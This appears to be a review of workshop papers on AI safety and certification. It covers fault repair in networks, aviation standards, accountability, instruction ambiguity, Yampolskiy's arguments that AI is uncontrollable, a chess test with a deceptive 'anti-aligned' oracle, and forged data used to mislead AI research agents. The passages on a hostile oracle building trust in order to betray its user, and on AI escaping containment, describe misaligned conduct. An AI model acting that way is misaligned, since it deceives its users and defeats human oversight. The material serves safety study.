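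For the repair tests, the researchers flipped only sign and exponent bits. With ten faults per image, the unprotected networks got at least 50% of the images wrong after weight faults and at least 32% after activation faults. Setting oversized values to zero cut the error rate to about 1% for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults. A more elaborate method, which infers each value's likely original size, did about as well. The simplest repair, which reduces an oversized value to the top of its normal range, worked much less well than zeroing for weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. One corrupted weight affects a whole map of activations, and this repair probably leaves many of them at the top of the range.

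### From error rates to a safety case

Geissler and colleagues fitted these results into a formula for risk:

loss = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

The total risk is this loss multiplied by its severity, summed over all types of fault. The formula counts a fault twice if the software neither detects nor repairs it, so the estimate is conservative.

To estimate severity, they retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images with 11 classes. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as by mistaking a pedestrian for a car or for empty background. Mistaking a car for a pedestrian was not critical, because it would only make a vehicle more careful. The most common critical error after weight faults was mistaking a pedestrian for a car, and the best repairs prevented over 99% of these errors. They also prevented over 91% of the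 most common critical errors after activation faults.

The case still has gaps. The researchers treated the probability of a fault as a fixed property of the hardware and did not measure it, so their figures apply only once a bit has flipped. An engineer would need to know how often bits flip to compare these figures with a target such as one failure in a million hours. With ten weight faults, 22% of VGG-16's runs and 26% of AlexNet's still ended in infinite or undefined numbers after repair. The researchers assumed that the system would notice this and rerun the calculation or switch to a backup, but a car at speed may have little time for either.

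The normal ranges come from training images. No fault-free test image exceeded them, but the test images came from the same collections as the training images. An unusual scene might exceed the ranges without any fault, and the software would then change a correct value.

### Cases written to justify a decision

A company that has already decided to launch a product can also write an assurance case to justify that decision. It can choose claims it knows it can support, collect favourable evidence, and leave out whatever does not fit. The result may look as orderly as an honest case. The danger is greater for learned components, because engineers have no agreed list of weaknesses that a reviewer could use to check for omissions.

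One response is eliminative induction, described in *Safe AI* (2022), in which confidence grows as engineers remove reasons for doubt. For the factory robot, they might ask whether all the test gestures came from people without gloves, or whether the same few workers appeared in most of the recordings. If they listed ten such doubts and resolved eight, they would report eight out of ten and name the two that remain. This makes a one-sided case easier to spot, although a team that wants a particular answer can still write a short list of doubts.

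*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by some of the first researchers to propose structured safety cases, also recommends a "more rigorous and critical" form of them, known as Assurance 2.0. The Fraunhofer proposal helps too if developers fix the numerical target and confidence level before testing, because they then cannot adjust the standard to fit the result.

A safety argument needs a competent reviewer from outside the company. The Fraunhofer researchers pointed out that judging an argument takes more expertise than completing a checklist. A certifier who accepts an argument also takes on some responsibility for the product's safety, and can no longer claim that it only checked compliance with a standard.

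### Why aviation needed a new standard

Aviation has relied on detailed standards for decades, and manufacturers now want to use machine learning in aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes jobs that conventional engineering cannot readily do, or does less efficiently, such as seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

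Under the existing standards, engineers trace every requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. Four authors from Airbus and Thales explained at the workshop why this does not work for a neural network. No line of its code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway", because that ability comes from the training data.

The data therefore become part of the specification. But if a dataset defines what a system should do, engineers have no basis for calling the dataset wrong. Suppose the training images for a runway detector contain no snow. Engineers can treat this as a defect only if they have a separate requirement for the detector to work in snow. The four authors concluded that a system needs some requirements that do not depend on its data.

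They also wanted explanations of a network's output to suit the recipient. A pilot needs a short explanation almost at once, while an accident investigator needs a complete record and can wait for it. Some of the best explanation tools are also learned models, so engineers would have to show that those are reliable too.

The authors belonged to a joint working group of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe, which calls the group WG-114, and SAE International in the United States, which calls it G-34. By 2021, the group had over 500 engineers from manufacturers, regulators and other organisations. In April 2021, SAE International issued *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviews the existing standards and outlines what a new one would need.

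The group planned to insert a machine-learning process between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. Engineers would use the system's requirements to derive separate ones for the data and the model. They would then prepare separate datasets for training the model, adjusting its settings and testing it. The software team would receive the test data and a description of the finished model so it could check the version installed on the aircraft. Engineers would also have to keep enough records to recreate the model later, for instance after an accident.

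The first version would cover only models that stop learning before they enter service, which excludes any system that adapts in use. This restriction makes certification much easier because the model that flies is the same one that was approved.

### The state of the rules in 2026

The working group aimed to release the standard by mid-2023. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it as AS6983, a process standard for developing and certifying safety-related aviation products that use AI. In December 2024, about 18 months after the target date, EUROCAE and SAE published a taxonomy of AI techniques, which EUROCAE (2024) presented as preparation for further standards. They had apparently not yet published the process standard.

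European regulation has moved further but is not final either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took public comments until March 2026, but had not responded to them as of 10 September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal sets general requirements for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. A second proposal will adapt these requirements to particular areas of aviation.

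In June 2026, EASA extended the guidance in its concept paper beyond such systems to cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and symbols) and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The 2021 paper had left AI techniques other than machine learning for a later version of the standard.

### Who answers for a failure

Even a system with a good safety argument will sometimes fail, and if several machines shared the task, it may be unclear which of them is accountable. *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams* (Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues, 2021) defined accountability as responsibility for failing to deliver a task that a team had received and was able to complete. It distinguished accountability from blame, which requires that an agent knowingly caused the outcome, and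 from legal liability.

A team is "weakly accountable" for a task if three conditions hold:

1. The task is undone when it is due.
2. The team had the job of completing it by then.
3. At some point after receiving the task, the team had a strategy that would have guaranteed success.

The team is fully accountable if, in addition, no smaller team within it is weakly accountable. Yazdanpanah and colleagues wrote these conditions in alternating-time temporal logic, a formal language for describing what a group can bring about over time, regardless of what everyone else does. Software can check the conditions automatically.

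In one example, a vaccination project needs six units of vaccine. Agent A can deliver five units, B three and C two. A planner gives the job to A and B, and also to A and C as a backup. Either pair could have delivered the six units, but no vaccine arrives, so both pairs are accountable. The method splits accountability equally between the pairs, then equally within each pair. A gets ¼ from each pair, or ½ in total, while B and C get ¼ each.

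This matches the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for sharing a joint gain or cost fairly. Shapley values are usually very slow to calculate for large groups, but here the time grows only in proportion to the size of the input.

The shares are fair only in a limited sense, because they depend on team membership alone. If A had delivered its five units and the other two had done nothing, A would still carry half of the accountability. The planner also made A's share twice that of each of the others by naming it in both teams. The shares could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they would be a poor basis for penalties.

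Learned components cause a further problem because the third condition requires a strategy that guarantees success. If a delivery robot's vision system fails once in 1,000 trips, its team can't guarantee success, so on a strict reading the team would never be accountable. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) develops a logic that includes probability and knowledge as well as time and strategic power. This logic can express a group's responsibility for taking a risk, which fits such a robot better.

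All of these methods need a reliable record of who received which task and what they were able to do, and developers have to plan for it before anything goes wrong. *Socio-technical co-Design for Accountable Autonomous Software*, a workshop poster that dblp lists under Ayan Banerjee, Imane Lamrani and three colleagues, was about accountability by design. Socio-technical design means planning software together with the people and organisations that will use it. For the vaccine project, that would include deciding who may assign tasks and who must step in when a delivery is late.

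## What did the papers argue about specifying and controlling more capable AI?

Safety arguments assume that people can specify what a system should do and correct it while it is running. Five of the workshop's papers, four of them posters, discussed whether people could do either with more capable AI. They are mostly arguments and proposals rather than experiments.

### Why instructions in ordinary language stay ambiguous

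*Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems* (Howe and Yampolskiy, 2021) collected ambiguities from every level of language. "Euthanasia" sounds like "youth in Asia". "Eliminate the target with a bomb" can mean bombing someone or attacking a person who carries a bomb. "No student solved exactly two problems" can mean that nobody's score was two, or that there were two problems nobody solved. The verb "dust" has opposite meanings, to sprinkle powder on something or to wipe dust off it.

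People usually settle such cases from context, though sometimes context isn't enough even for them. A program that always picks the most likely reading will be wrong whenever the speaker means a less likely one.

The two researchers modelled conversation as a Markov chain to argue that care alone cannot remove the problem. In a Markov chain, the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state. Their model has two states, ambiguous and clear, and each new utterance is one step.

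| State now | Ambiguous after the next utterance | Clear after the next utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | α | 1 − α |
| Clear | 1 − β | β |

They assumed that all four probabilities are above zero. A clear conversation then stays clear for n further utterances with probability βⁿ. If β is 0.99, for example, the probability is 37% for 100 utterances and less than 1% for 500. Ambiguity is certain to appear in an endless conversation.

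The calculation is correct, but nearly all of the conclusion is already in the premise. If every utterance carries a fixed risk of ambiguity, ambiguity will eventually occur. The same model also makes it certain that each ambiguity will clear up, because 1 − α is above zero. In the long run, the conversation is ambiguous (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) of the time, or only about 2% if α is 0.5 and β is 0.99. Howe and Yampolskiy acknowledged that any finite conversation might contain no ambiguity, and every real instruction is finite. Their result is weaker than their title. Somebody building a voice-controlled car mainly needs to know how often misreadings happen and how much harm they do.

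In their car example, a passenger says "Drive me up to Oxridge" and the software interprets this as "Drive me off a bridge". They conceded that the mistake is dangerous only if a spoken command can override the part of the car that keeps it on the road. The failure in a second example is harder to guard against. Two firms have always accepted each other's contracts, so an automated negotiator trained on that history accepts one that its owner would have refused.

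Howe and Yampolskiy also worried that a more advanced AI could write deliberately ambiguous contracts or software requirements. They warned that a tool for detecting ambiguity could help train such a system, and called this a generalisation of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The risk looks more like ordinary dual use, where one tool serves both good and bad purposes.

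### Remedies for ambiguity

The most practical remedy the papers suggested is for the system to hand the decision to a person when an instruction is unclear, which works only if the system notices the ambiguity. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, safety and epistemic risks in AI discourse* (2026) describes the worry that models pick one reading of an ambiguous instruction and act on it. The post also discusses a finding that patterns of activity inside a model seem to reflect its uncertainty about meaning. Examining these patterns might be more informative than asking the model whether it is confident.

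Another suggestion was to borrow from prefix codes, in which no symbol's code is the beginning of another's. If A is 0, B is 10 and C is 11, then 01011 can only be ABC. But such a code guarantees only that the receiver recovers the right symbols. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that Claude Shannon's theory of communication, on which these codes rest, assumes fixed rules for encoding and decoding. No code can repair a misunderstanding that begins before encoding, when a person puts an intention into words.

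*Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* uses computer models to argue that a machine communicating with a new user should start with a moderately ambiguous code, because different people attach different meanings to the same terms.

Making an instruction clear also doesn't help if the instruction is wrong. For example, a cleaning robot told to leave no visible dirt could obey by covering the dirt with a rug.

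### Four kinds of control

Howe and Yampolskiy cited two earlier results by Yampolskiy alongside their own. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) argued that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a smarter system, even knowing its final goals. If you could predict its every decision, you could make the same decisions yourself, so it would not be smarter than you. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that the more accurate an explanation of an AI's decision is, the harder it is to understand.

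His poster *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence* draws on such results, and his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the case in detail. The 2020 paper distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
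| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it judges that the passenger needs exercise |

Explicit control leaves the person in charge but is unsafe, because the machine carries out bad orders literally. Delegated control may be safe, but it puts the machine in charge. Implicit and aligned control fall between these two and trade some human control for some safety. In Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*, Yampolskiy concluded that people living beside advanced AI can be "protected or respected, but not both".

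He also used a paradox to argue against explicit control. If someone orders the machine to disobey, obeying means disobeying and disobeying means obeying, so neither response counts as following orders.

The wider argument has three steps:

1. To control an advanced AI, people must be able to predict it, understand it, verify it and give it unambiguous instructions.
2. People cannot do these things perfectly with a system smarter than they are.
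3. Therefore people cannot fully control such a system.

### Does imperfect control mean no control?

The conclusion follows only if control requires each of those abilities to be perfect, and it generally doesn't. A beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win, and that every move will be legal. Safety often requires only limits on what a machine can bring about, not a prediction of its exact actions. The paradox has the same weakness, since it applies only to a machine that must obey every possible order. A useful machine could reject a contradictory one.

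*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) makes a more rigorous argument of the same type. It uses Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. If a perfect detector of harmful programs existed, someone could use it to check a program that runs another program to the end and then does harm. This combined program does harm exactly when the other program stops, so the detector would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. Perfect containment of every possible program is therefore impossible.

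But engineers do not have to judge every possible program. They can build programs they can check and refuse to run the rest. The Stanford researchers at the same workshop proved properties of particular small networks without contradicting Turing. It is a much harder question whether anyone can do this for a system as capable as the one Yampolskiy had in mind. That is a fair reason for worry, but the theorem does not settle the question.

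The standard of control in these arguments is very high. Sawsan Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, which is more control than any airline has over its pilots. The workshop's certification papers instead assumed that some risk would remain and addressed how much was acceptable.

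A defender of Yampolskiy could reply that small risks add up. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing at each decision and makes a billion independent decisions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. If a single failure is enough to end human control permanently, even that low failure rate is not very reassuring. This is a better argument than the paradox, although it assumes that one bad decision leads straight to catastrophe. Much of safety engineering tries to prevent that with limits, backups and time to intervene. The remaining disagreement is about whether these safeguards would hold against a machine that understands them better than its supervisors do.

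Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, objected to impossibility claims of this sort in 2008. He wrote that saying something cannot be done is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that people once said heavier-than-air flight was impossible. Yampolskiy argues that the burden of proof lies with those who think control is possible, because nobody has formally established that it is. The lack of a proof is a good reason not to build such a machine yet, but it does not show that safety is impossible.

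### Human-level AI and general AI

How well partial control works depends on how much more capable the machine is than its supervisors. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy argued that researchers obscure this gap when they use "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably. He gave the hypothetical example of a company's new AI that fails when asked to multiply two numbers and remember a phone number, and whose makers explain that it is human-level and that most people would fail too.

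Nobody would be impressed, because people expect a machine to do such things easily. Yampolskiy concluded that humans are not general intelligences. They are good at a limited range of tasks, and a general AI would handle those and many others.

He presented this as a proof in both the poster and its preprint, *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). The argument depends heavily on the definition of "general". A person with pencil and paper can multiply large numbers. No physical machine can do every conceivable task either, so a strict enough definition would exclude everything.

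The practical point holds despite this objection. Computers already far exceed people in memory and speed, so a machine would be well ahead of people overall as soon as it matched them in everything else. Developers might therefore never get to practise on a system that is only as able as its supervisors. Tests scored against human performance would also reveal little about abilities that people lack.

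### A chess adviser that might be lying

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed chess as a way to practise sooner, because it is a narrow field in which machines are already far ahead of people. Their paper, *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, is the preprint of their workshop poster.

Here, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. Its users might ask it how to cure cancer and then decide whether to act on the answer. The hope is that a hostile oracle could do only limited harm, partly because nobody would fully trust it. The proposers considered the approach only moderately promising, and likely to work for a short time at best.

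In the experiment, a chess player gets advice from one of two oracles, both much stronger than the player. The friendly oracle's advice is meant to help the player win, and the "anti-aligned" oracle's advice is meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each oracle but not which one is giving the advice. The odds are bad enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player can gain only by telling good advice from bad.

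At first, all the participants would be machines, because training requires millions of games. The researchers suggested the method behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They would train the player together with both oracles, and the opponent separately so that it does not adapt to the oracles' presence. Before the experiment, they would adjust the computing power of the player and the opponent to match them in strength.

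The player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested, which would show whether the advice made a difference. The main result would be the lowest probability of a friendly oracle at which the player still listens to the advice. A threshold of 40% would be less encouraging for the oracle approach than one of 20%, because advice would then be useful only from a fairly trustworthy source.

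Players with little chance of winning may follow advice they don't trust, which would mislead the experimenters. If a prize is behind one of ten doors and the player has no idea which, the player does better by following any adviser with more than a 10% chance of being friendly. A chess player in a hopeless position is in much the same situation. Miller and colleagues therefore wanted to track the player's estimated chance of winning, so that they could distinguish obedience out of desperation from real judgement.

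### When a good record proves good intentions

Miller and colleagues used another door game to show when a player can work out which oracle it has. One of many doors has a large prize behind it, another has a small prize, and the rest have nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice.

In an invented example, one prize is worth 10 and the other 2. A friendly oracle first names the door with the larger prize. A hostile oracle could earn trust the same way, but it would have to let the player win 10 for a chance to deny them 2, so it won't. A player who finds the larger prize can therefore safely trust the second suggestion. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types of oracle behave differently enough to tell apart.

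One of the empty doors could also hide a trap that takes 100 from the player, but only if the player opens that door second. A hostile oracle would then give away 10 to cause a loss of 100. It would behave just like the friendly one in the first round, so the player would learn nothing from a good first suggestion. A good record is evidence of good intentions only when a hostile adviser would lose more by building it than it could gain from a later betrayal. With a powerful AI, the gain from betrayal could be enormous.

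Human players would come later and make the task harder for both oracles. Perfect play can look bizarre, as it does in endgames that computers have solved, so a friendly oracle may need to find moves that also look strong to its player. The researchers proposed testing whether it helps to allow longer messages, explanations or questions, or to have both oracles debate in front of the player. Explanations may not help, because people often judge advice by how convincing it sounds, and a hostile oracle can also sound convincing.

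The preprint contains no results and acknowledges the limits of the idea. A chess oracle cannot teach people to resist a machine that manipulates them into acting against their own interests, and developers who outwit one might wrongly conclude that they could handle a far stronger system. Chess is also an unusually easy test because the player soon finds out who won, while a bad answer about a medicine or a bridge might take years to show.

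### AI-made attacks on science

In *Epistemic defenses against scientific and empirical adversarial AI attacks*, Aliman and Kester (2021) considered how people could use AI to corrupt published research. Much of the knowledge people use to check a machine's advice comes from that research. They defined such an attack as the deliberate use of AI-generated material to distort knowledge in science or engineering. Their two cases were fabricated data that mislead security engineers and generated text that manipulates scientific writing. They said these attacks were technically feasible but not yet common.

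In a follow-up chapter, Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Immoral programming*, cited an experiment in which experts read false reports of cyberthreats generated by a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experts labelled most of them as true. The chapter also explains the three defences that the poster proposes:

- Explanation-anchored science judges work mainly by how well it explains something, rather than by its data alone. Journals could use registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before any results exist.
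- Trust-disentangled science judges a claim by its content and ignores whether a person or a machine produced it. Researchers then don't have to win an endless contest between generators and detectors of fake text.
- Adversarial science asks researchers to state bold theories that a test could easily refute, and then to try to refute them.

The second defence works better for theories than for measurements. A reader can examine an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a forged table of measurements may look plausible, so it matters a great deal who took the measurements and whether anyone else has repeated them. Registered reports do not solve this, since someone with an excellent plan can still invent the results.

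The spread of AI research agents has made forged data a more pressing problem. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) reports that such agents may blindly trust anything that looks like a scientific artefact. An attacker can mislead them by putting false data on the open web, without hiding instructions in it or knowing which database an agent will consult. Repeating the measurements would expose the forgery, but that usually costs far more than making them up.
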